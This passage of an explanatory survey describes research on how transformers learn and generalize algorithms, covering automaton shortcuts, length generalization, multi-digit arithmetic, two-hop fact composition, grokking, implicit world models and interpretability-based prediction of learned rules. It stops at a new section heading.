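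An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. It reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to each one. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate automata in far fewer steps than one per symbol. A transformer can first work out the combined effect of each pair of neighboring symbols, then of each group of four, then eight, and so on, so 1,000 symbols take only ten rounds. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. In the odd-or-even task, for example, the network can count all the ones at once and then check whether the total is odd.

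Trained transformers found shortcuts that were nearly perfect on sequences like those in their training data but less accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual share of ones. The counting shortcut can fail this way because a network trained only on totals up to 40 may learn which of those are odd without learning anything about 57. The remembering machine does not have this problem, because each of its steps depends only on its current state and the next symbol.

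Liu and colleagues also made transformers behave more like the remembering machine by training them to write down the state after each symbol and restricting their attention to recent positions. This greatly improved their accuracy on longer sequences.

### Which algorithms carry over to greater length

Networks can handle longer inputs on some tasks without such help. Hattie Zhou, Arwen Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to predict which ones in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They used a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can easily do. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in this language solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out simpler solutions that work only on short inputs.

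Small changes to a copying task can affect whether a network handles longer sequences. If no symbol appears twice, the network can find the last symbol it copied in the original sequence and write the one that follows, a short program that works at any length. If symbols repeat, that symbol may appear in several places, so it alone doesn't determine what comes next. As the conjecture predicts, transformers copied longer sequences successfully when all symbols were different and failed when symbols repeated.

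Ordinary addition is also hard to express in this language, because the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from far to the right. Zhou's team made the task easier by having the networks write the answer from right to left and by marking which digits belonged together. With both changes, the networks could add longer numbers than those in training.

Later theory supports part of the conjecture. Huang, Yang and colleagues (*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, 2024) analyzed an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer, by a particular mathematical measure, that fits all inputs up to some length. They proved that for any task that can be expressed in a related language, this learner eventually finds a solution that works at every length. Their theory also correctly predicted that trained transformers would struggle with the odd-or-even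 task and with copying repeated symbols. The guarantee applies only to the idealized learner, because real training may not find the simplest solution.

### Matching pieces of earlier computations

Larger language models may fail on long problems because they rely on stored fragments of computation. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Faith and Fate*. They drew problems such as multiplication as graphs. Each point is an intermediate result, and arrows show which earlier results it depends on. Larger problems have more points and longer chains of arrows.

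GPT-4, then the strongest public model, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without special training. After fine-tuning on many smaller multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problem sizes from its training data but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the training examples included written-out steps.

Dziri and colleagues then checked which pieces of each test problem's graph had appeared in the training data. Correct answers came much more often from problems whose pieces the model had already seen, including whole chains of steps. They concluded that the model solved problems by matching familiar pieces rather than by applying a general procedure.

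The matching result is stronger evidence for this than the drop in accuracy with size. Accuracy can also drop with size when a model has learned the correct procedure but makes occasional errors in carrying it out. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, the model will solve about 90% of ten-step problems but only 37% of hundred-step problems. The matching result is not conclusive either, because frequent pieces might be easier for other reasons.

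### Does writing out the steps create a procedure?

A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text and work through a problem a little at a time, instead of solving it all in one pass through its layers. For 5847 × 2, it can write that 7 × 2 is 14, keep the 4 and carry the 1, then compute 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and continue until it reaches 11694. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first on single-digit multiplication, small additions, picking out a digit and joining digits together, and then on whole multiplications with every step written out. They report that this substantially improved the model's ability to carry out the algorithm and generalize.

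A model that writes plausible steps may still be following heuristics, and researchers publicly disputed in 2025 whether this was happening. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used puzzles to test models trained to reason at length before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

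Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles became large enough. Near that size, the models also began to reason for less time, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Familiarity with the puzzle also seemed to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution was much shorter. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few larger river crossings in training.

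Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed. He also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could produce. Models succeeded when asked to write a program to generate the moves for 15 disks.

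The objection about the river crossings is correct, but the one about output limits explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi results. At 20 tokens per move, ten disks need about 20,000 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) ran modified versions of both tests. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work on it in smaller stages. They solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travelers when a solution existed.

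A model that writes a correct program can state the procedure, perhaps because it has memorized a well-known one, but it may still be unable to follow the procedure for a thousand moves. A mistake somewhere in those moves could mean that the model lacks the procedure or that it failed to carry it out, and the puzzle scores alone can't show which.

### Written carries in addition

Addition can be examined more closely because the correct carry at every step is known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved at successive stages of post-training. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from preferences between answers, and finally received rewards for correct answers. Dalton gave each version sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers and asked for either the answer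 alone or the answer with its steps.

| Version | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| After preference training | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's improvement was statistically significant, and a direct comparison didn't establish that it gained more from written steps than the first version did. The figures include only sums for which the model finished both kinds of response. The final version often failed to finish its written steps on six-digit sums, so its results cover only a selected group of problems.

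The written steps did seem to improve. When Dalton swapped steps between versions, all three were most accurate with those written by the final version. The improvement therefore came mainly from writing more useful steps rather than from reading them better.

To test whether the model used the carries it wrote, Dalton blocked its attention to particular sentences while it continued a solution. Blocking only the sentence that added a carry was no more disruptive than blocking a random sentence, but the sentence before it usually stated the same carry. When Dalton blocked both, the final version changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he blocked a random pair. This suggests that the model used the written carry and could recover it from either sentence. However, blocking both sentences also changed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, which weakens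 the evidence.

Probes could also identify carries in the model's internal signals, about equally well in the first and final versions, but Dalton couldn't use these signals to control the addition. One method replaced internal signals with those from a sum that had the opposite carry. If the model were following the school procedure with that signal as its carry, only the digit in that column would have changed, but this never happened in 64 attempts. A more flexible method produced the expected answer in 12.5% of cases for the final version. The model may store carries in a more complicated form, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

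Changing the format also lowered the final version's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of prompt. It fell from 86% to 57% when the model had to write the answer's digits from right to left, even though the school procedure produces them in that order, and to 56% when a vertical line separated the digits of the numbers to be added. The tests used different sums, and the model may simply have had trouble with unusual instructions, but such a large drop suggests that its method depended on the usual format.

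The sums with the longest chains of carries were among the easiest. All three versions got at least 96.8% of them right, compared with 66 to 74% for sums that seemed from their digits to involve carries but had no long chain. If errors simply accumulated with every carry, the long chains should have been harder. Some of them were special cases such as 9999 + 1, which appeared in the model's training data and which a single heuristic could solve.

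## Why can a network know two facts and fail to combine them?

A network can store a fact in a place or form that lets it answer a direct question but not a question that requires recalling another fact first. "Where was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Barack to his wife, Michelle, and the second goes from Michelle to her birthplace, Chicago. Michelle is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

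Language models often fail to combine two facts even when they can answer a direct question about each. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama3-8B on questions about real people and places. The model got both underlying facts right for 1,029 of the two-hop questions, but still answered 420 of those incorrectly.

If a network doesn't write out the intermediate step, it has to complete both hops in one pass through its layers. An early layer can retrieve "Michelle", but only later layers can use that result. If the network stored Michelle's birthplace only in its early layers, it can't retrieve the birthplace, because those layers have already run.

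### Facts missing from the later layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this problem with invented facts. They created 2,000 entities and linked each one to others through 20 relations, which made 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on about 274,000 two-hop combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of all the combinations. The other 95% can be called practiced facts, because the network was trained to combine them.

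The network fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but until then it got at most 9.2% of new combinations of practiced facts right. It then grokked, becoming almost perfect on these combinations after roughly 50 times as many steps. On combinations of held-out facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit. The layers up to the fifth retrieve the bridge, and the remaining layers use the bridge and the second relation ("born in") to retrieve the answer. The network therefore needs two copies of Michelle's birthplace, one in the early layers for the direct question and one in the later layers for two-hop questions. Training creates the later copy only if the fact serves as a second hop in some training example. For a held-out fact, a later copy would use weights without improving the answer to any training question.

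Counting copies also explains why the network groks. Memorizing everything would require storing about 314,000 items, one for each fact and each combination. The two-stage circuit stores at most 78,000: all 40,000 facts once and the 38,000 practiced ones a second time. This makes it more efficient in the sense Varma and colleagues proposed for modular addition. As this account predicts, the network generalized sooner when training included more combinations per fact, while a larger dataset with the same ratio made no difference.

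Networks did better on comparisons. Judging whether Barack is older than Michelle also requires two facts, but a network can look up both ages at the same time. In the comparison experiment, the early layers retrieved both values and the later layers compared them, so the network needed only one copy of each fact. It also answered correctly for facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

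Pretrained language models seem to have a similar layer problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a model's internal signal from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the model another chance to complete the second hop and corrected up to 66% of the failed answers.

### Which facts the circuit covers

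Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a similar setup in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* but also tested pairs of one held-out and one practiced fact. With enough training, the network could use a held-out fact in the first hop, but never in the second. The researchers then removed certain practiced facts from the second hop only. The network could still use these facts in the first hop, but it failed on exactly the questions that needed them in the second.

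Success in the first hop may depend on how familiar the entity is. In Ye's experiment, the held-out facts were about entities that appeared in training combinations through other facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) left some starting entities out of all training combinations and reported that no network generalized to them.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an equally sharp divide with ordinary sentences. They trained versions of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of the person's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some people and tested them on two-hop questions about others. When the training text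 had included combined facts about a person, the best model answered 76% of the questions correctly. When it had included only single facts, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% in every condition.

The wording of the combined facts also mattered. Accuracy rose to 54% with sentences that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, but sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves. No version could answer three-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

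Venuto and Venuto extended a network's rule to held-out facts without training on any combinations of them. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact into the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. In a small world of 200 entities, accuracy on combinations of held-out facts rose from near zero to 100%. The facts the network had practiced combining also had to appear in the new format, presumably because they linked it to the combinations the network had already learned. When only some of the held-out facts appeared in the new format, the network generalized partially, and in a larger world of 2,000 entities it didn't generalize at all.

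The circuit in these networks is therefore a limited-scope rule, and its scope depends on how each fact appeared in training.

### Using the same layers twice

If later layers lack a copy of the fact, one remedy is to give early and later layers the same weights. Wang and colleagues did this with the two halves of their network, which eventually learned to combine held-out facts, though much later than it learned to combine practiced ones.

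*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) varied how many times the signal passed through the same block of four layers. With one pass, the network never learned to combine held-out facts. It learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* examined how such a network learns to combine facts, again with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, 5% of which were held out of the combinations used in training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the middle layers began to produce the correct bridge entity for held-out facts, but the network couldn't yet use it reliably. Accuracy on combinations of held-out facts stabilized only after 1 million steps.

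Additional training examples shortened this wait. If the held-out facts are that Michelle is Barack's wife and where Michelle was born, the extra examples pair each with a practiced fact, as in "Where did Barack's wife study?" and "Where was Craig's sister born?" (Craig is Michelle's brother). The test question, "Where was Barack's wife born?", remains new. With these examples, the network learned the same circuit within 0.3 million steps, and every correct answer to a test question went through the right bridge. The network had therefore already learned how to combine facts by training on the practiced ones, and the rest of the long wait was spent gradually bringing the held-out facts into the same circuit.

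Shared weights don't guarantee success, however. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-pass network on two separate groups of 500 entities and included combinations from only one group. The network got 71.1% of new combinations right in that group and 8.3% in the other. This test was harder than Kohli's, in which the held-out facts were scattered among familiar entities.

After the first pass, the network gave the right bridge a probability of almost 1 in both groups, so a missing bridge didn't cause the second group's failure. But the internal signal for "Michelle" at that point only loosely resembled the one the network receives when Michelle's name is in the question. The network had learned to look up her birthplace from the name, not from its own intermediate result. When Fu and colleagues blended the two signals about equally between passes, accuracy in both groups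 rose to nearly 100% without further training.

### Fake grokking

A network can also answer held-out combinations correctly without the circuit. In another experiment in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, the extra training examples used held-out facts only in the second hop, as in "Where was Craig's sister born?" Test accuracy again rose late in training, which looked like grokking. But when the researchers decoded the middle layers, they did not find the right bridge alongside the correct answers. They call this "fake grokking".

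Their decoding method, the logit lens, treats a signal from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a prediction. Failing to find the bridge suggests that the network found the answer some other way, though it could also mean that the bridge is stored in a form the method can't read. Finding the bridge is not conclusive either, because Ye and colleagues could decode it in 92% of cases while their network was still memorizing, before it could answer new combinations.

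Ye and colleagues also ran a stricter test, copying the presumed bridge from one question into another. For example, they might copy the signal for Michelle into "Where does Angela's husband work?" If the network then names Michelle's workplace, it uses that signal as a bridge. Copying almost never had this effect during memorization but often did once the network could generalize.

Other training methods can also produce correct answers by a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added examples in which the network only had to repeat the bridge entity. These examples enabled it to answer held-out combinations, but apparently by linking Barack directly to Chicago. The method didn't work when Venuto and Venuto tried it on their more complex task.

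### Newly taught facts

Teaching the network new facts is another way to expose fake grokking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* fine-tuned its networks on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old ones, and combinations of the old ones. The fake-grokked networks memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

Networks with the real circuit did better, but only when the new fact belonged in the first hop. After learning that Dana's wife is Michelle, they could often give the birthplace of Dana's wife right away. If the new fact was Michelle's favorite food, they could still get from Barack to Michelle but usually failed to give the favorite food of Barack's wife. To use new facts in the second hop, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined them.

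The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found could explain this. A new fact in the first hop leads to a bridge the network has already been trained to use. A new fact in the second hop has to be retrieved from an internal signal, even though the network learned it from a name in the question. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* didn't test this explanation, and its results apply only to transformers that reuse the same weights. Standard transformers do worse even with old facts.

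### What ordinary language models can do

Most language models don't reuse their layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four of them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional characters, such as who Russ is married to and where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included two-hop questions about 450 such pairs of facts, and the test used another 243 pairs. The models could answer the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but otherwise they did no better than chance.

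Layer order alone can't explain this failure. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store first-hop facts in its early layers and second-hop facts in later ones, but this didn't help. They suspect the model learns "Hay" as an answer to one question and as the subject of another, and can't use one internal signal for both. Fu and colleagues later found such a mismatch in their looped network.

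The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. They could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. After Llama 3 8B learned a fictional person's favorite programming language, for example, it could sometimes name that language's creator. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% of the direct questions about the languages and other real things. The new fact always came first, which is also the position in which new facts worked in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*

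For facts from pretraining, success varies a lot with what links the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the link was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

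Newer models are much better at combining facts. A LessWrong post from January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got 34% of three-hop questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini and Opus scores came from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%.

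*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions. On a selection of problems that Sol handled badly, Astra did well on some but still did badly on others.

We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement comes from a more general rule. Larger training sets may contain more facts in combination, which would let a limited rule cover more facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents have this effect.

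Language models may not always find the bridge before the answer. Liu and colleagues saw the bridge appear first in two-hop questions, but often not in longer chains. On four-hop questions, the final answer became decodable in Llama3-8B at about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge did. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, a model can fail to combine two known facts because the question doesn't trigger strong enough recall of one of them, or because the later layers select the wrong fact.

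## Can tests or a look inside show which kind of solution a network has learned?

Tests and a look inside the network can each narrow down the possibilities, but usually neither settles the question alone. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes inputs on which they give different answers. Looking inside can reveal things that test scores don't show. In fake grokking, for example, the answers were correct but the expected circuit was absent. But a circuit found on familiar inputs may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

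### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small component that outputs the judgment.

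On an ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also agreed on most individual examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on another 526.

McCoy and his coauthors then tested the copies on sentences for which simple heuristics fail. Under one such heuristic, a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%, and guessing would have given 50%. So even the best copy could not reliably distinguish subjects from objects. The copies varied this much on only one of the test's six main categories.

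McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many solutions that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The copies that relied on word overlap and the copies that did better lie in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

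The rule a network follows can also change back and forth during a single training run. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either to the front gives the same question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question, but moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

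All the training questions fit both rules. The networks also practiced repeating statements, and the kind of statements determined which rule the networks learned. None of the 50 networks learned the main-verb rule when no statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", but most did when every statement had one. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

With a mixture of both kinds of statement, many runs never settled. The researchers measured this as the average change in accuracy on the unusual questions from one saved version of the network to the next:

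instability = (1/T) × Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|,

where Aₜ is the accuracy of version t and T is the number of versions. If accuracy goes from 20% to 70% and then to 30%, the average change is 45 percentage points. Runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100%, whatever the mixture. In the others, accuracy kept swinging while the ordinary test score stayed perfect. A score of 60% on the unusual questions may therefore reflect only the moment at which training stopped.

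However, stable training doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a general rule. When the practice statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the main-verb rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule.

### A street map that could not exist

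Even a network that nearly always takes a valid next step may have no coherent model of its domain. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

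In their main experiment, they trained transformers on driving directions between intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or east. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random ones, without giving either a map.

The researchers used two tests of whether the networks had nevertheless learned one:

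- **Compression.** If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible from there. A network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both routes.
- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible from one place and impossible from the other. The network should recognize these.

They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with a random legal one.

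| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of telling continuations recognized) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of steps | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of steps | 0% | 74% |

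Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the second network's directions implied. Some of its streets would have to pass over others, and some labeled northwest ran east. Occasional mistakes don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Yet the network with this impossible map handled detours well. Compression is a strict test, because a pair of routes fails if the network accepts any continuation after one route but not the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each direction in it a probability above 1%. A low score shows that the network's map isn't fully coherent, but how much this matters depends on the use. Both tests also require a domain whose states and rules are completely known, such as a street grid or a board game.

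The researchers found a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues determined the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets, giving it a compression score of 21%.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Another approach is to teach a network something new and see how it generalizes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this to planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other kinds of motion:

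F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if it already represented masses and distances in a usable form.

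Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer on a larger set of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law, so the task was feasible. They conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had separate heuristics for different tasks and samples.

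This result depended on details of the training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and it couldn't compute the force without accurate distances. They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates and added some noise to make long predictions more stable.

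What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100, probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the force was almost perfectly recoverable and the ellipse less so. A short calculation suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that sees only the last two positions has everything it needs to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. It can hardly predict well without working out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this gave more accurate predictions.

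The ellipse method is a correct procedure for a planet circling a sun, so it is closer to a limited-scope rule than to a bag of heuristics. A test of ordinary predictions would favor it over the force-based method. Liu and colleagues' evidence for the force is weaker in one respect than the original test, because a probe shows only that information is present, while fine-tuning tests whether the network can use it for something new.

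### Two readings of the Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing disks on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's disks. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board position from the networks' internal signals, which suggested that the networks had a model of the board. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that such a network's computations were instead a collection of rules of thumb.

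Both can be true, because a probe shows that the network contains information about the board, not how it produced that information. Suppose one heuristic marks a square as black after a certain pattern of moves, and hundreds of others do the same for other patterns. Together they could produce a nearly correct board in most games, and a probe would find it, even though no part of the network follows the general rule for flipping disks. The helix and the heuristics in GPT-J's arithmetic are compatible for much the same reason.

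The network may also represent only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but its board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

In a further test, researchers gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two series of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. Training on Othello had not made the transformer more likely to treat identical positions alike. The trained networks were also more likely to confuse different positions when those positions allowed the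 same legal moves.

What an Othello network learns also depends on the games it was trained on, so a finding about one network may not hold for another. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. The two scored similarly on probes and tests of legal moves. But the championship network usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same position, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The synthetic network did well on both of these tests.

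### The heuristics hypothesis

Some researchers go further and propose that everything a neural network computes is a combination of heuristics, which are simple learned functions, with later ones using the outputs of earlier ones. If this "heuristics hypothesis" is right, even planning and multi-step reasoning consist of heuristics, and researchers could explain an answer by finding the ones that produced it.

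The main objection is that the hypothesis rules out almost nothing. Any computation can be broken into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. Column addition, for instance, is a lookup of digit sums and carries, repeated for each column. If an algorithm that is always correct and a set of rules that fails on many inputs both count as combinations of heuristics, the hypothesis can't predict which inputs a network will get wrong.

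Proponents reply that the testable part is the claim that people will be able to understand the pieces. But people can understand each piece without understanding the whole, as with a computer made of billions of simple logic gates. A more testable version of the claim would set limits in advance, for instance that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones. A network that broke those limits would be evidence against the claim.

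A dispute over ciphers shows how hard the loose version is to refute. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are by far the most common in online text, so heuristics learned from common examples should work best on those. A letter-by-letter procedure with occasional slips should work best on small shifts. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it was more accurate on small shifts, but its accuracy also spiked at 13. This looks like a mixture of memorized cases and an imperfect procedure. A defender of the hypothesis replied that GPT-4 might have heuristics that each move a letter one place, and might be able to chain them only a limited number of times. That could be right, but such a chain is hard to distinguish from a procedure that makes mistakes.

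### Predicting behavior from the inside

An explanation meets a stricter standard if it predicts what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. In training, valid strings such as "(())" were properly nested, and invalid ones such as "())" had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each but in the wrong order.

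Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Some networks accepted all the test strings, as a counting rule would, others rejected nearly all of them, as a nesting rule would, and many fell in between.

Eighteen networks accepted a test string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which would probably have removed the heuristic. Examining a network only on ordinary inputs can therefore be misleading, since it may use a different method on other inputs.

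To predict each network's rule, the researchers looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head tracked the positions at which more parentheses had closed than opened, as after the third symbol of "())(". Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most test strings had such a head.

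The researchers also made predictions for networks they had set aside. The table shows how often each method ranked a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 85% | 73% |
| General statistics of attention | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

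The training settings here are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay. When other networks with the same settings were available, the settings were the best guide to which solution a network had learned. Looking inside the network was more useful when the settings were new.

A component can predict which rule a network has learned without causing the network to follow that rule. Two types of tracking head were equally good signs of the nesting rule. When the researchers disabled attention patterns, networks with one type became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but networks with the other type became better at it. Disabling attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the test strings, so an ablation that changes nothing on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a component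 doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues found a similar predictive sign in 79 networks that learned the question task Qin's team used. Disabling the relevant heads in those networks made almost no difference. In both cases they knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare many networks, but someone examining a single large language model has neither advantage.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure for networks that combine known parts. If a network has a general rule for "twice", the same operation should turn its internal signal for "jump" into the one for "jump twice", and its signal for "walk" into the one for "walk twice". Their "homomorphism error" measures how far this fails:

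error = average distance between S(jump twice) and f(S(jump)),

where S is the internal signal for a phrase, f is the operation that best represents "twice", and the average covers many phrases.

They trained tiny transformers on commands like those in SCAN and inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training examples. As they added more of these words, the error grew and accuracy on longer commands fell. A curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But accuracy fell only from about 47% to 42%, and the number of meaningless words drove the changes in both error and accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the error could predict which of two otherwise similar networks will generalize.

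An and Du also trained networks to reduce the error directly, which improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, though the reason is unclear. In this experiment, they defined the signal for "jump twice" as the average of the signals for its two words, and the operation received both signals as input. An operation that averaged its inputs would have had no error, even if the network had no general rule for "twice".

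### Choosing inputs that decide

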